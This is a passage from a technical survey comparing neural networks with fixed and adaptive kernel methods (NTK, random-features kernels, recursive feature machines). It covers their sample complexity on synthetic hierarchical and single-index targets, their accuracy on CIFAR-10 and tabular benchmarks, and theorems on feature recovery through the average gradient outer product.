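As a control, Ganguli and Constantinescu fitted the smooth functions cos(kπz) of a single variable, for k from 1 to 5. They tuned the kernel's penalty on validation data, and gave the network 2,048 neurons and a more careful optimiser. With 50 examples and k = 1, the network's error was 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ and the kernel's was 3.4 × 10⁻⁵. With 5,000 examples, the kernel's error was about 10⁻¹¹ and the network's about 10⁻⁷. The difference between the methods did not grow with k, which fits their theorem that slowly varying targets produce no exponential gap. The network's error at 5,000 examples is close to 1/2,048², or 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, which is the order of magnitude of the error a network of this width makes with any amount of data, so adding neurons would probably have reduced the error more than adding examples.

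A small network can represent the sawtooth of depth L exactly, but no training run recovered it from about L = 5 onwards. Ganguli and Constantinescu tried greater depth and width, residual connections, layer normalisation, smooth activations and two optimisers. Every configuration ended at a test loss of about 1/12. The sawtooth's values are uniformly distributed on [0, 1] and so have variance 1/12, which means the networks had learned to predict the mean.

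They report no kernel run on the sawtooth, but the equation for the effective penalty can be used to predict the result. At L = 5 the function has 16 peaks, and the NTK needs about 100 examples to recover half the amplitude of the function's main frequency. With 1,000 noiseless examples, it should leave only about 0.1 per cent of the variance unexplained. The kernel should therefore beat every network they trained at this depth, although the theorem on the best-fitting network gives the opposite ranking for large L.

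Wojtowytsch and E found that the difference between max_i(x_i − a_i) and max_i(−x_i − a_i), for fixed numbers a_i, is hard for two-layer networks to learn in high dimensions. No two-layer network represents it with a bounded total weight, even at infinite width. The error of a trained network with 1,500 neurons fell more slowly as the dimension grew. In 250 dimensions with 4,000 examples, the training error dropped quickly while the test error rose. Petrini (2023), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks*, reports that fully connected networks can also do poorly when rotations or small smooth deformations of the input leave the label unchanged. Such a network may overfit, and a kernel can then be the better choice.

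The outcome of a synthetic comparison thus depends heavily on the target, which the experimenters usually picked with a theorem in mind. A large gap on parities shows that the theorem's mechanism operates at d = 30, but not how often practitioners meet targets that behave like parities.

### Random hierarchies

Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) introduced the random hierarchy model in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, in an attempt to make synthetic data more like language and images, and measured how many examples different learners need. In this model, a label expands through L levels of rules into a string of symbols. They give each level its own vocabulary of v symbols, draw the rules at random once and keep them fixed.

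Take two labels and three levels, where each symbol expands into a pair (s = 2) by one of m = 3 rules. The input is a string of eight symbols, and generating it takes one choice of rule at the top level, two at the next and four at the last. Seven choices among three options give 3⁷ = 2,187 strings for each label. In general there are

n_c · m^((d−1)/(s−1))

possible inputs, where n_c is the number of labels and d = s^L is the length of the string.

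Cagnetta and colleagues trained networks with stochastic gradient descent and a scaling that lets the weights move, and averaged over ten draws of the rules and the initial weights. They counted the examples needed to bring the classification error below a tenth of the error of random guessing. For convolutional networks whose filters match the blocks of the tree, the count followed

n* ≈ n_c · m^L

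for every vocabulary size they tried. Since L = log d / log s, this is a power of d. Deep fully connected networks, which have no information about the blocks, needed more examples by a further factor of about 2^L when s = 2. The formulas give these counts for m = v = n_c = 8 and s = 2:

| Levels L | Symbols in the input | Deep convolutional | Deep fully connected | All possible inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
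| 2 | 4 | 512 | 2,048 | 4,096 |
| 3 | 8 | 4,096 | 32,768 | 17 million |
| 4 | 16 | 32,768 | 524,288 | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ |

Two-layer fully connected networks did much worse. They needed a number of examples proportional to the number of possible inputs even to reduce the error to 70 per cent of that of random guessing. Since these shallow networks could also change their features, this part of the experiment isolates the effect of depth.

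To isolate feature learning, Cagnetta and colleagues took the NTK of a convolutional network whose blocks matched the target's and trained a kernel classifier until it converged. With few examples, the kernel's error was close to the trained network's, because the kernel can also use correlations between a block and the label. With more examples, the trained network's error went to zero, while the kernel's error levelled off well above zero, even when the training set contained nearly all possible inputs.

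The experiments with two-layer networks and the kernel used only L = 2, where an input has four symbols, and varied the vocabulary size instead of the length. At L = 2, the deep network needs about v³ of the v⁴ possible inputs as examples when m = n_c = v, so the measured advantage is a factor of order v. The claim that shallow and lazy learners need exponentially many examples in d therefore relies on extrapolating the pattern to longer strings.

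The experiments also gave some evidence of how the trained networks solve the task. Cagnetta and colleagues replaced a pair of input symbols with another pair representing the same hidden symbol and measured how much each layer's output changed. From the second layer on, the change nearly vanished once n reached about n_c · m^L. The layers became insensitive to swaps at all levels of the tree at about the same sample size, whereas in the 2026 proof by Ren and colleagues the layers learn one after another. That proof leaves open the case of an unknown tree, but the results for fully connected networks in the experiment suggest that an unknown tree raises the required sample size by only another power of d.

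Gradient descent can fail to learn a target even when it is hierarchical. Cagnetta and colleagues also chose the rules so that every block of symbols occurs equally often with every label, which removes the correlation between any single block and the label. Deep convolutional networks whose architecture matched the blocks then stayed close to random guessing, even when trained on more than 90 per cent of all inputs. With two symbols, two rules and two labels, the label in this version of the model is the parity of the whole input.

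*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) uses such grammars to study diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step, and finds that the number of examples they need to learn a grammar is polynomial in the length of the data. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) covers grammars with very uneven frequencies, a variation that Cagnetta and colleagues had suggested. It also notes that all these models are limited because a tree cannot describe effects that depend on context, and suggests that such effects may explain why transformers and convolutional networks perform differently.

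### Single-index targets learned in context

In all these experiments the learner adjusts its weights to one target. A pretrained language model can also learn a new task from solved examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed, which is called in-context learning. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, October 2026) compared a kernel and a feature learner in this setting.

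Each prompt contains solved examples (x_ℓ, y_ℓ) and a query x_0, with 32 variables per input. All the labels in a prompt come from one unknown direction, and the link is

(√3/2) z + (√2/4)(z² − 1),

which has three quarters of its variance at degree 1 and one quarter at degree 2. The feature learner averages y_ℓx_ℓ over the examples, which gives the same kind of estimate of the direction as one gradient step on a wide network. It then compares this average with the query through a trained 32 × 32 matrix, and passes the resulting number through a trained function of one variable. The kernel learner first maps every input to all 559 linear and quadratic features, then does the same averaging and comparison with a trained 559 × 559 matrix, and has no final function. The target lies within the span of its features.

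Gu and colleagues trained both on prompts with 1,024 examples each, drawn from a pool of 24 directions. Always predicting zero gives an error of 1.

| Test directions | Training prompts | Kernel learner | Feature learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the pool | 36,864 | 0.088 | 0.061 |
| In the pool | 1,200,000 | 0.037 | 0.046 |
| New | 36,864 | 0.675 | 0.421 |
| New | 1,200,000 | 0.657 | 0.354 |

The feature learner outperformed the kernel learner except on directions from the pool after a very large number of prompts. In that case, the kernel learner's 312,481 trainable parameters let it store the 24 directions more accurately. Neither did well on new directions, as expected, since 24 directions cannot span 32 dimensions. These figures come from a single training run of each model and agree closely with formulas from the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics.

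Gu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited prompts and directions, the kernel learner needs on the order of d^k examples in the prompt to recover the degree-k part of the link, while the feature learner recovers all degrees together from order d examples. This is the same staircase as for rotation-invariant kernels, with prompt length in place of training set size. In the noiseless case with d = 32 and 1,024 examples, their formulas give an error of 0.20 for the kernel learner and 0.05 for the feature learner. The kernel learner would need about 9,200 examples to reach 0.05.

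The theorem requires a link function with a linear part, which makes the direction easier to find. It also shows an advantage of the kernel learner, whose error always falls when the prompt at test time is longer. The feature learner's error can rise, because its final function of one variable is tuned to the prompt length used in training.

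## Comparisons on images and other natural data

Nobody has a formula for the function that maps a photograph's pixels to its label, so on natural data researchers can only train kernel methods and neural networks on the same examples and compare their test errors. Most have used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, each a 32 × 32 colour photograph from one of ten classes.

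### The record on CIFAR-10

*On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) gave the first algorithm that exactly computes the NTK of a convolutional network with pooling. Earlier work had approximated the convolutional NTK with the gradients of a finite random network, which lowers accuracy. The paper's best kernel came from a network that averages its last layer over all positions in the image. To compute it, the algorithm compares every pixel of one image with every pixel of the other, about a million pixel pairs for each of 1.25 billion pairs of training images. With 11 layers, the kernel classified 77.4 per cent of the test images correctly, ten points more than the best earlier fixed kernel. A finite network of the same design reached 82.9 per cent.

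The following year, Shankar, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Kernels Without Tangents*, built better kernels from simpler steps. They start from the inner products between pixels, then repeatedly add up the similarities over 3 × 3 neighbourhoods, apply a fixed nonlinear function and average over 2 × 2 blocks. These steps mirror the layers of a convolutional network, but the result is a random-features kernel, which leaves the inner weights frozen. Even so, it did much better than the NTK. With mirror images added to the training set it reached 89.8 per cent, against 93.4 per cent for the matching network. (They chose one setting of the kernel method on the test set, which added about 0.3 points.)

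In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) found the same ordering of kernels for three kinds of network. The random-features kernel usually matched or beat the NTK, so the small movements of the inner weights in lazy training usually did not help.

Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, spread the computation over many machines and enlarged the training set to a million images by adding randomly altered copies. Their kernel reached 91.2 per cent accuracy, a record for fixed kernels. Milsom, Anson and Aitchison (2024), in *Stochastic Kernel Regularisation Improves Generalisation in Deep Kernel Machines*, still cited 91.2 per cent as the best result for fixed infinite-width kernels. Their kernel reached 94.5 per cent, but it learns its features from the labels.

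| Comparison | Added training images | Kernel accuracy | Network accuracy | Kernel error ÷ network error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | none | 77.4% | 82.9% | 1.3 |
| Shankar and colleagues | none | 88.2% | 91.2% | 1.3 |
| Shankar and colleagues | mirror images | 89.8% | 93.4% | 1.5 |
| Lee and colleagues | none | 83.5% | 84.9% | 1.1 |
| Adlam and colleagues | 20 times the data | 91.2% | 96.0% | 2.2 |

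The gap has stayed between about one and six percentage points. The ratio of errors is largest in the last row, where the best fixed kernel makes more than twice as many mistakes as the network. But the two results in that row used different training data. The network's figure comes from Shankar and colleagues, who also blanked out random squares in the training images, while Adlam and colleagues did not.

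This gap is much smaller than the one the lower bounds describe for parities, where a kernel explains almost none of the variance. Fixed kernels classify about 90 per cent of CIFAR-10 correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing, so most of these labels are not hard for fixed features in the way parities are. Much of the accuracy of the kernels in the table comes from their convolutional design, which favours functions of neighbouring pixels. A plain Gaussian kernel gets 57.4 per cent on the same images.

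Most exact comparisons use small images because exact kernels take so much computation. Adlam and colleagues also ran a kernel on Tiny ImageNet (200 classes, 64 × 64 pixels). It reached 44.7 per cent accuracy, between two finite networks (43.1 and 45.4 per cent) that were also trained without data augmentation. At full ImageNet's usual resolution of 224 × 224 pixels, each kernel entry would take 2,401 times as much computation as on CIFAR-10.

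### How much depends on the set-up

Shankar and colleagues compared a five-layer network with its kernel under two kinds of preprocessing. With ordinary rescaling of the pixels, the kernel reached 77.7 per cent accuracy and the network 87.8. Whitening, a linear transformation that evens out the variance of the inputs across directions, raised the kernel to 85.8 and the network to 89.8, narrowing the gap from ten points to four.

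Depth can change which method is more accurate. In Arora and colleagues' experiments with pooling, the three-layer kernel reached 70.5 per cent accuracy and the three-layer network 63.8 per cent. With four or more layers, the network was more accurate by five to seven percentage points.

Tuning matters as much. Lee and colleagues trained an eight-layer convolutional network without pooling. With a small learning rate alone, it reached 60.7 per cent accuracy, below its kernel's 66.8. With a larger learning rate, a penalty on the weights and early stopping, it reached 77.5, which is arguably the fairer figure because practitioners tune their networks. But a large learning rate and a weight penalty also push training out of the lazy regime, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of better tuning from that of more feature learning.

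Training on altered copies of images favours networks because a network can use a new copy at every pass with almost no extra computation, while for a kernel each copy is another training example. Shankar and colleagues point out that 100 copies of each image make the kernel matrix 10,000 times larger. On CIFAR-100, their kernel reached 65.3 per cent accuracy without mirror images, against 64.7 for the matching network. With mirror images, the kernel reached 68.2 per cent and the network 71.4. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training and has no clear kernel counterpart, raised the network to 74.7 per cent.

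### How the gap changes with more data

A single accuracy figure depends on all these choices, and which of two methods is more accurate can change with the size of the training set. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, therefore compared how fast test error falls as the training set grows. Their task was to tell dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m, a large set of realistic images generated by a model trained on CIFAR-10. They fitted each method's test error with a power law, n^(−β), where n is the number of training images.

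| Method | Exponent β | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.307 | 10 times |
| Its infinite-width NTK | 0.213 | 26 times |
| NTK of the finite network at initialisation | 0.185 | 42 times |

If these power laws hold, the ratio of the infinite-width kernel's error to the network's grows like n^0.094, nearly doubling with each thousandfold increase in data. The network kept its advantage when Vyas and colleagues changed its width, its learning rate within the practical range, and the optimiser. The curves are also smooth, without the plateaus that the theorems predict for kernels on inputs with no preferred direction. Adlam and colleagues also found steady power laws for three kernels over four to five orders of magnitude in n. Images vary much more in some directions than in others, so kernels learn each polynomial degree over a range of n.

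The comparison is less clear with little data. On small subsets of CIFAR-10, Shankar and colleagues found that a plain network did much worse than both their kernel and the NTK, but the network did better than both when they added batch normalisation. They suspect that the plain network trained badly.

The strongest evidence that lazy training itself causes the gap comes from Vyas and colleagues, who widened a network while keeping its training set fixed at 4,000 images. They scaled the weights so that training became lazy as the width grew. The network's error fell at first, then rose towards that of the infinite-width kernel. The same happened, more strongly, when the task was to classify digits in photographs of house numbers as odd or even. The architecture and data stay the same in these runs and only the distance from the lazy limit changes, although the result depends on the weight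 scaling.

### Taking the kernel from a partly trained network

A network has a tangent kernel at every moment of training, defined by the gradients of its output with respect to its current weights. If feature learning explains the gap between networks and kernel methods, this kernel should improve during training.

In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) trained 20-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs (passes over the data). At a chosen epoch, they replaced the network with its first-order Taylor expansion around the current weights and trained only that linear model from then on. Switching at the random initial weights is ordinary NTK training. When they switched after three or four epochs of normal training, the linear model's final error was a third or less of the error from NTK training. When they switched between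 epochs 30 and 90, its error matched that of the fully trained network.

Some of that gain comes from the partly trained network's output, which the expansion keeps, rather than from the kernel. The linear model therefore starts with whatever the network already predicts correctly. Vyas and colleagues removed this advantage by dropping the output term and fitting only the gradient features. When they took a kernel from a network trained on n images and fitted it to the same n images, its error was nearly the same as the network's.

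In another test they trained networks on different numbers of images, up to about a million, and fitted each resulting kernel to only 500 images. The error kept falling as the number of training images grew. The 500 labels were too few to explain this improvement, so the kernel must carry information from the labels used to train the network. The counting argument therefore does not apply to it.

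The two groups describe the timing of the kernel's change differently. Fort and colleagues found that the kernel changed rapidly in the first two or three epochs, then drifted slowly at a constant speed. Vyas and colleagues found that it hardly improved for the first 140 batches, about half an epoch, and then improved at a steady rate on logarithmic axes until the network had nearly fitted its training data. These findings are compatible, because an error that falls by the same factor with every doubling of time drops quickly at first on an ordinary axis and then seems to level off. But they suggest different theories. If the kernel settled after a few epochs, one could describe a network's training as a short phase of feature learning followed by kernel regression. But Vyas and colleagues found that the network's error fell faster with more data than that of any kernel frozen at a fixed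 point in training. For kernels frozen after training on 16,000 and 64,000 images, the exponents of this decline were only about 0.10.

These experiments show that networks learn useful features from photographs, but not whether those features resemble a single direction, a composition of polynomials or something else, such as insensitivity to small shifts. No one can yet test whether Ganguli and Constantinescu's explanation for synthetic targets holds for photographs, because that requires knowing the target.

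### Where fixed kernels do as well or better

Small tables of data are one such case. According to Shankar and colleagues, Arora and co-authors found in 2020 that the NTK beat random forests, Gaussian kernels and polynomial kernels on 90 datasets from the UCI repository, each with at most 5,000 examples. Following an earlier benchmark, that study chose each method's settings on a single held-out part of the data, which is unreliable for such small datasets. When Shankar and colleagues used the average over four held-out parts instead, the Gaussian kernel scored 83.4 per cent on average and the NTK 83.2. Kernels remain a good choice for small tables, but these results give no reason to prefer one derived from a network.

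Adlam and colleagues tested kernels on larger scientific datasets, with between 82,000 and 350,000 training examples. One task was to predict how mutations affect a protein in the shell of a virus used for gene therapy. The benchmark splits the data into training and test sets in six ways. On three of them, the convolutional kernel had higher rank correlations than the best previously reported method (0.81 against 0.79, 0.84 against 0.75, and 0.64 against 0.48). On the other three, its correlation was 0.03 to 0.05 lower. Another task was to predict the biological activity of small molecules. A kernel built from a graph network had an average precision of 0.265, compared with 0.202 and 0.227 for two ordinary graph networks and 0.301 for the best entry on the public leaderboard. Adlam and colleagues used labels to select the kernels, choosing each from 1,000 candidates by its performance on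 a small subset.

Fully connected networks on images are the best-known case of a kernel outperforming a neural network. On CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues measured 46 to 48 per cent accuracy for a three-layer fully connected network and 58 per cent for its NTK. Large learning rates, a weight penalty and early stopping raised the network only to 55 per cent. Feature learning does not seem to be the cause, because the linearised version of the same network, which cannot learn features, did just as badly, at 43 to 49 per cent. Averaging the predictions of 64 networks with different random starts brought both versions up to 58 per cent. Most of the deficit therefore comes from the random initial weights, whose effect the infinite-width kernel averages away.

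Averaging did not make fully connected networks better than their kernel, however, while averaged convolutional networks with pooling clearly beat theirs. Lee and colleagues note that Mario Geiger and co-authors had earlier found the same difference between architectures. The overfitting that Petrini reports for deformation-insensitive targets may explain why feature learning fails to help fully connected networks. Small deformations rarely change the label of a photograph, but a fully connected network is not designed to ignore them. Training on altered images can help it learn to do so. With random crops and mirror images, the tuned fully connected network reached 69.4 per cent, whereas the kernel of Adlam and colleagues reached 64.1 per cent with twenty times the data.

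## Kernels that adapt their features to the data

If fixed features cause the failures in the theorems and experiments so far, a kernel method whose features depend on the labels should avoid them. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues introduced such a method, the recursive feature machine (RFM), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022), and published the work in *Science* in 2024. An RFM runs kernel regression several times, using each fit to change the kernel for the next, and contains no neural network.

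### How a recursive feature machine works

The kernel contains an adjustable d × d matrix M:

K_M(x, x′) = exp(−γ √((x − x′)ᵀ M (x − x′))).

M starts as the identity matrix, which gives the ordinary Laplace kernel. Each round has two steps.

1. Fit a predictor f̂ by kernel regression with the current K_M.
2. Compute the gradient of f̂ at every training input and replace M by

M = (1/n) Σ_i ∇f̂(x_i) ∇f̂(x_i)ᵀ.

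This matrix is the average gradient outer product (AGOP). For a unit vector u, the number uᵀMu is the average squared slope of f̂ in the direction u. Using K_M is the same as applying the original kernel to M^(1/2)x, so the next fit works on inputs stretched along the directions in which the last fit changed quickly and compressed along the others.

Many later versions add a small multiple ηI of the identity to M. Without this term, a direction with zero weight in one round keeps zero weight in every later round, because the next predictor cannot vary along it.

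Radhakrishnan and colleagues took the idea for their kernel method from trained networks. The matrix W_1ᵀW_1 describes how a network's first layer stretches its inputs. On four tasks with photographs of faces, the correlation between this matrix and the network's average gradient outer product (AGOP) was 0.97 or higher. Their proof that the two matrices are proportional covers only special cases, such as a network trained on a single example from zero first-layer weights.

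One of their experiments used 553 photographs of planes and trucks with a small star added to the corner, white for one class and black for the other. The first kernel fit classified 55.8 per cent of the test images correctly. After several rounds M had concentrated on the star's pixels, and accuracy reached 100 per cent.

The lower bounds for fixed features do not cover these later rounds, because the functions k(x_i, ·) now contain M, which depends on the labels. The projection lemma does not give a useful bound even if M is treated as a tuned parameter, like the width of a Gaussian kernel. Its bound weakens in proportion to the number of values the parameter can take, and M can take a different value for every possible direction. The convex-hull argument also fails, as it does for a tuned penalty.

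### One round on a single direction

Take d = 100 and the target

f*(x) = z + He_4(z)/√24, with z = ⟨w*, x⟩ and ‖w*‖ = 1.

Each term has variance 1. A fixed rotation-invariant kernel needs on the order of 10⁸ examples to learn the second term.

Suppose there are 1,000 examples and the first kernel is exp(⟨x, x′⟩/d), with almost no ridge penalty. The effective penalty is then ν ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁴. The kernel's eigenvalue is about 10⁻² at degree 1 and 10⁻⁸ at degree 4, so the fit recovers 93 per cent of the amplitude of z and almost none of the quartic. The fit leaves about 60 per cent of the variance unexplained.

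The fitted function is thus roughly linear, f̂(x) ≈ ⟨β̂, x⟩, and the cosine of the angle between β̂ and w* is about 0.95. A linear function has the same gradient everywhere, so M ≈ β̂β̂ᵀ and uᵀMu ≈ ⟨β̂, u⟩². The value of uᵀMu is 0.87 along w*, and below 0.01 along a typical direction orthogonal to w*, even including the small nonlinear part of the fit.

With a safeguard of η = 0.01, the transformed inputs have more than forty times as much variance along w* as in a typical other direction. By Ghorbani and colleagues' formula for inputs with a few stretched directions, the effective dimension is then below 100/40 = 2.5. The number of examples needed for degree 4 falls from the order of 100⁴ = 10⁸ to the order of 2.5⁴ ≈ 40.

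The second fit can therefore learn the quartic term from the same number of examples, though the tilt of β̂ limits its accuracy. The best function of ⟨β̂, x⟩ leaves about 23 per cent of the variance unexplained, mostly from the quartic term. Further rounds can reduce the tilt because their gradients come from a better predictor.

### The recovery theorem

The example relies on heuristic formulas. Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*, proved in May that the first round finds the relevant directions for a broad class of targets. They consider f*(x) = h(Ux), where U has r orthonormal rows and h is a polynomial, and they make four assumptions:

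- The inputs are uniform random signs.
- The number of directions r and the degree of h stay fixed as d grows.
- The kernel is a smooth function of ⟨x, x′⟩/d with non-negative derivatives at zero. The Gaussian and exponential kernels qualify, but the Laplace kernel of the original RFM does not.
- No single input coordinate carries too much of the relevant directions. For one direction w*, every squared entry has to be smaller than about d^(−1/2+δ/4), where δ comes from the sample size below.

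The last assumption matters because every input coordinate is ±1. If w* pointed along the first axis, z would equal x_1 = ±1 and He_4(z) would always be −2, so the quartic term in the target would reduce to a constant.

They show that with n = d^(p+δ) examples, where p is a whole number and 0 < δ < 1, M converges to the AGOP of the part of the target with degree at most p. If this part varies along all r directions, the r leading eigenvectors of M span the correct subspace in the limit.

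A kernel fit that captures only the part of the target up to degree p can predict badly, because everything above degree p remains in its error, but it can still reveal the directions the target depends on. For z + He_4(z)/√24, where z is the projection of the input on w*, about d^(1+δ) examples reveal w*, while accurate prediction with the original kernel takes d⁴. For z_1z_2 + ½He_2(z_1)He_2(z_2), where z_1 and z_2 are projections on two directions, the term z_1z_2 reveals both directions from d^(2+δ) examples.

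Adapting the kernel helps little on some targets. The link z³ − 3z has no Hermite components below degree 3, so the theorem requires more than d³ examples to find the direction, and with that many the original kernel already predicts well. A network that takes two gradient steps on each batch needs only about d examples. The first round of an RFM cannot transform the labels as the network's second step does, because kernel regression is linear in the labels.

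The theorem also doesn't cover the second fit. Zhu and colleagues prove that the update stretches the inputs along every relevant direction by a factor of at least √(1 + κ/η), where κ is the smallest average squared slope of the low-degree part along the relevant directions. The proof needs η to exceed the error in M, which is about d^(−1/4) when n = d^1.5. With η at about that size, the variance along the relevant directions grows by a factor of d^(1/4), and the formula for stretched inputs gives an effective dimension of d^(3/4). (Zhu and colleagues conjecture d√η, or d^(7/8), which would be a smaller reduction.) Since d^1.5 is the square of d^(3/4), one such round would bring the kernel to the threshold for degree 2, still far from the threshold for the quartic.

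In their simulations at d = 100, five rounds substantially reduced both the prediction error and the angle to the true directions. They also tried directions with only about four non-zero entries, which violate the assumption about single coordinates. They take the results as a sign that recovery holds more widely than the theorem guarantees.

### Reweighting one coordinate at a time

For targets that depend on a few input coordinates, the diagonal of M is enough. In *Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions*, Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2025) give each coordinate a weight w_i equal to the average squared derivative of f̂ with respect to x_i, plus a safeguard. They rescale the weights to sum to d and refit on fresh examples. Their theorem assumes random-sign inputs and a polynomial target of fixed degree.

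Consider

f*(x) = x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 + x_1x_2x_3x_4.

The kernel's eigenvalue for a product of coordinates is proportional to the product of the corresponding w_i/d. In the first round every weight is 1, so the four-way product has an eigenvalue of order d⁻⁴, which is too small for the fit to learn it. The fit finds x_1 and x_2, and their weights rise until w_1/d and w_2/d hardly shrink with d. The eigenvalue of x_1x_2x_3 is then roughly proportional to w_3/d, as if the term had degree 1. The next fit finds x_3, and a later one finds x_4. Neural networks learn by the same staircase mechanism, using gradient steps instead of kernel fits.

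The difficulty of learning a target depends on its leap complexity k, the smallest number such that its terms can be ordered with each adding at most k new coordinates. Zhu and colleagues proved that slightly more than d^(k−1/2) examples per round are enough, with a number of rounds that does not grow with d. The half power arises because the relevant coordinates initially have a weak signal. With n = d^(p+δ) examples, the coordinates of a degree-(p+1) term get weights of order d^(2δ−2), which exceed the order-1/d weights of irrelevant coordinates once δ is above ½.

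The table compares the orders of growth, ignoring constants and logarithms, and gives their values at d = 100. The last column comes from an earlier theorem on two-layer networks.

| Target | Leap k | Fixed rotation-invariant kernel | Reweighted kernel | Two-layer network with SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 + x_1x_2x_3x_4 | 1 | d⁴ (10⁸) | d^0.5 (10) | d (100) |
| x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3x_4 | 2 | d⁴ (10⁸) | d^1.5 (1,000) | d (100) |
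| x_1x_2x_3x_4 | 4 | d⁴ (10⁸) | d^3.5 (10⁷) | d³ (10⁶) |

Adaptive weights help enormously on a staircase and very little on a pure parity, where no lower-degree term points to the relevant coordinates.

In simulations the reweighted kernel did better than this comparison suggests. On the first target with d = 500, about 270 examples per round were enough for the weights of x_3 and x_4 to stand out. It also beat fully connected networks on the second target at d = 100, even though the network's bound is lower there. The networks had two to six layers, and the paper reports their best result across several widths, batch sizes and learning rates. When the inputs were 200 pixels from CIFAR-10 photographs, with labels from the first target, the two methods did about equally well.

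Part of the advantage comes from the method's assumption that the relevant directions are input coordinates, which a randomly initialized fully connected network does not make. When Zhu and colleagues rotated the target by a random matrix, they had to use the full AGOP, more examples, and forty rounds instead of ten.

### Results on tables of data

Some columns of a table often matter much more than others for predicting the label, so tabular data suits a method that reweights its inputs. Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared the RFM with other classifiers on 121 tabular datasets. They used the Laplace kernel as the control because it is the same as an RFM without reweighting.

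| Method | Average accuracy on 121 datasets |
|---|---|
| RFM | 85.4% |
| Laplace kernel | 83.8% |
| NTK | 82.7% |
| Random forest | 82.0% |
| Neural network | 79.4% |

Learning features added 1.6 percentage points, and the gain was generally larger on the larger datasets. When Zhu and colleagues ran the same benchmark in 2025, the RFM scored 85.2 per cent and the coordinate-wise method 84.7 per cent. Random forests scored 80.0 per cent in their run, two points lower than in the table, so small differences on this benchmark are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

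*xRFM* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to large tables. It splits the data in two at the median along the leading eigenvector of the AGOP, repeats this until each part has at most about 60,000 examples, and fits a separate RFM to each part. It also tunes the shape of the kernel and chooses between the full AGOP matrix and its diagonal. In a comparison with 31 other methods on 300 datasets, xRFM ranked first on the 100 regression tasks and third on classification. It significantly outperformed both kernel ridge regression and the original RFM.

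Adaptive kernels no longer lead, but they are competitive with well-tuned tree methods. *TabArena* is a regularly updated benchmark that scores methods by Elo, a rating based on how often each method beats the others. In May 2026, *TFM-Retouche* (2026) listed xRFM at 1,334 after tuning and ensembling, against 1,360 for XGBoost and 1,388 for CatBoost, two methods that combine many decision trees. The uncertainty on each score is about 50 points, so the three are close. With default settings, xRFM scored only 1,029. By September, according to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), every method in the top ten was either a pretrained network for tables or an automated system that tunes and combines many models.

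### Clusters that need different directions

An RFM learns one matrix for the whole input space. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, August 2026) showed that this can severely limit RFMs when different groups of inputs depend on different directions.

The setting has K equally likely clusters and 2K input coordinates. In cluster c, the first K coordinates are all 0 except for a 1 in position c. The last K coordinates are independent standard normal variables, and the label is g(x_(K+c)), where g is a fixed function that is bounded, Lipschitz and not constant. For example, with K = 3, the input (0, 1, 0, 0.4, −1.2, 0.7) belongs to cluster 2 and has the label g(−1.2).

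Within cluster c the gradient points along coordinate K + c. Averaged over the clusters, the true AGOP gives the same weight to each of the last K coordinates and no weight to the first K. It correctly separates the two halves of the input but contains no information about which coordinate belongs to which cluster. Exchanging the clusters' coordinates, or rotating all the directions together within the last K coordinates, would leave the matrix unchanged. The features therefore do not depend on which of these targets produced the labels, so the counting argument applies again.

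Abedsoltan and colleagues gave the kernel this exact matrix and allowed any added multiple of the identity and any ridge penalty. The degree-q part of the target lies in a space of order K^q dimensions, so with K^A examples the kernel learns no part of degree above A. A bounded, nonconstant function has variance at infinitely many degrees, so the error stays above a positive constant at every polynomial sample size. The theorem does not cover an RFM that estimates the matrix from data.

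However, this constant can be small. For the smooth link g(z) = erf(z), with K⁷ examples, the unlearned degrees account for only 0.16 per cent of the variance.

The exponent 7 is the relevant one because it appears in the guarantee for the network. Abedsoltan and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network reaches a vanishing error with about K⁷ examples. The guarantee concerns the best-fitting network among those whose squared weights have a bounded sum, and it does not show that gradient descent finds this network. The proof builds neurons that each serve one cluster. For example, the pair

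max(0, x_(K+c) + b x_c) − max(0, x_(K+c) + (b − 1) x_c)

is a ramp in x_(K+c) when the input belongs to cluster c, because x_c = 1. In every other cluster x_c = 0, so the two terms are equal and cancel. Sums of such ramps approximate g separately in each cluster.

A second theorem in the paper does concern training, and shows that, from a very small random initialization, each neuron aligns early on with the mean and the relevant direction of a single cluster. But the theorem assumes unlimited data, covers only early training, and uses a cubic link, which is unbounded, so the lower bound does not apply to it. No theorem yet shows a trained network succeeding on a clustered target where the RFM provably fails.

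Abedsoltan and colleagues trained networks with 4,096 hidden neurons on 20,000 to 500,000 examples from 1, 2, 10 or 50 clusters. With one or two clusters, the recursive feature machine (RFM) did about as well as the networks and much better than a plain Laplace kernel. As the number of clusters grew, its advantage over the Laplace kernel shrank, and the networks outperformed both. Separate RFMs, each fitted to one cluster using the true cluster labels, did at least as well as the networks.

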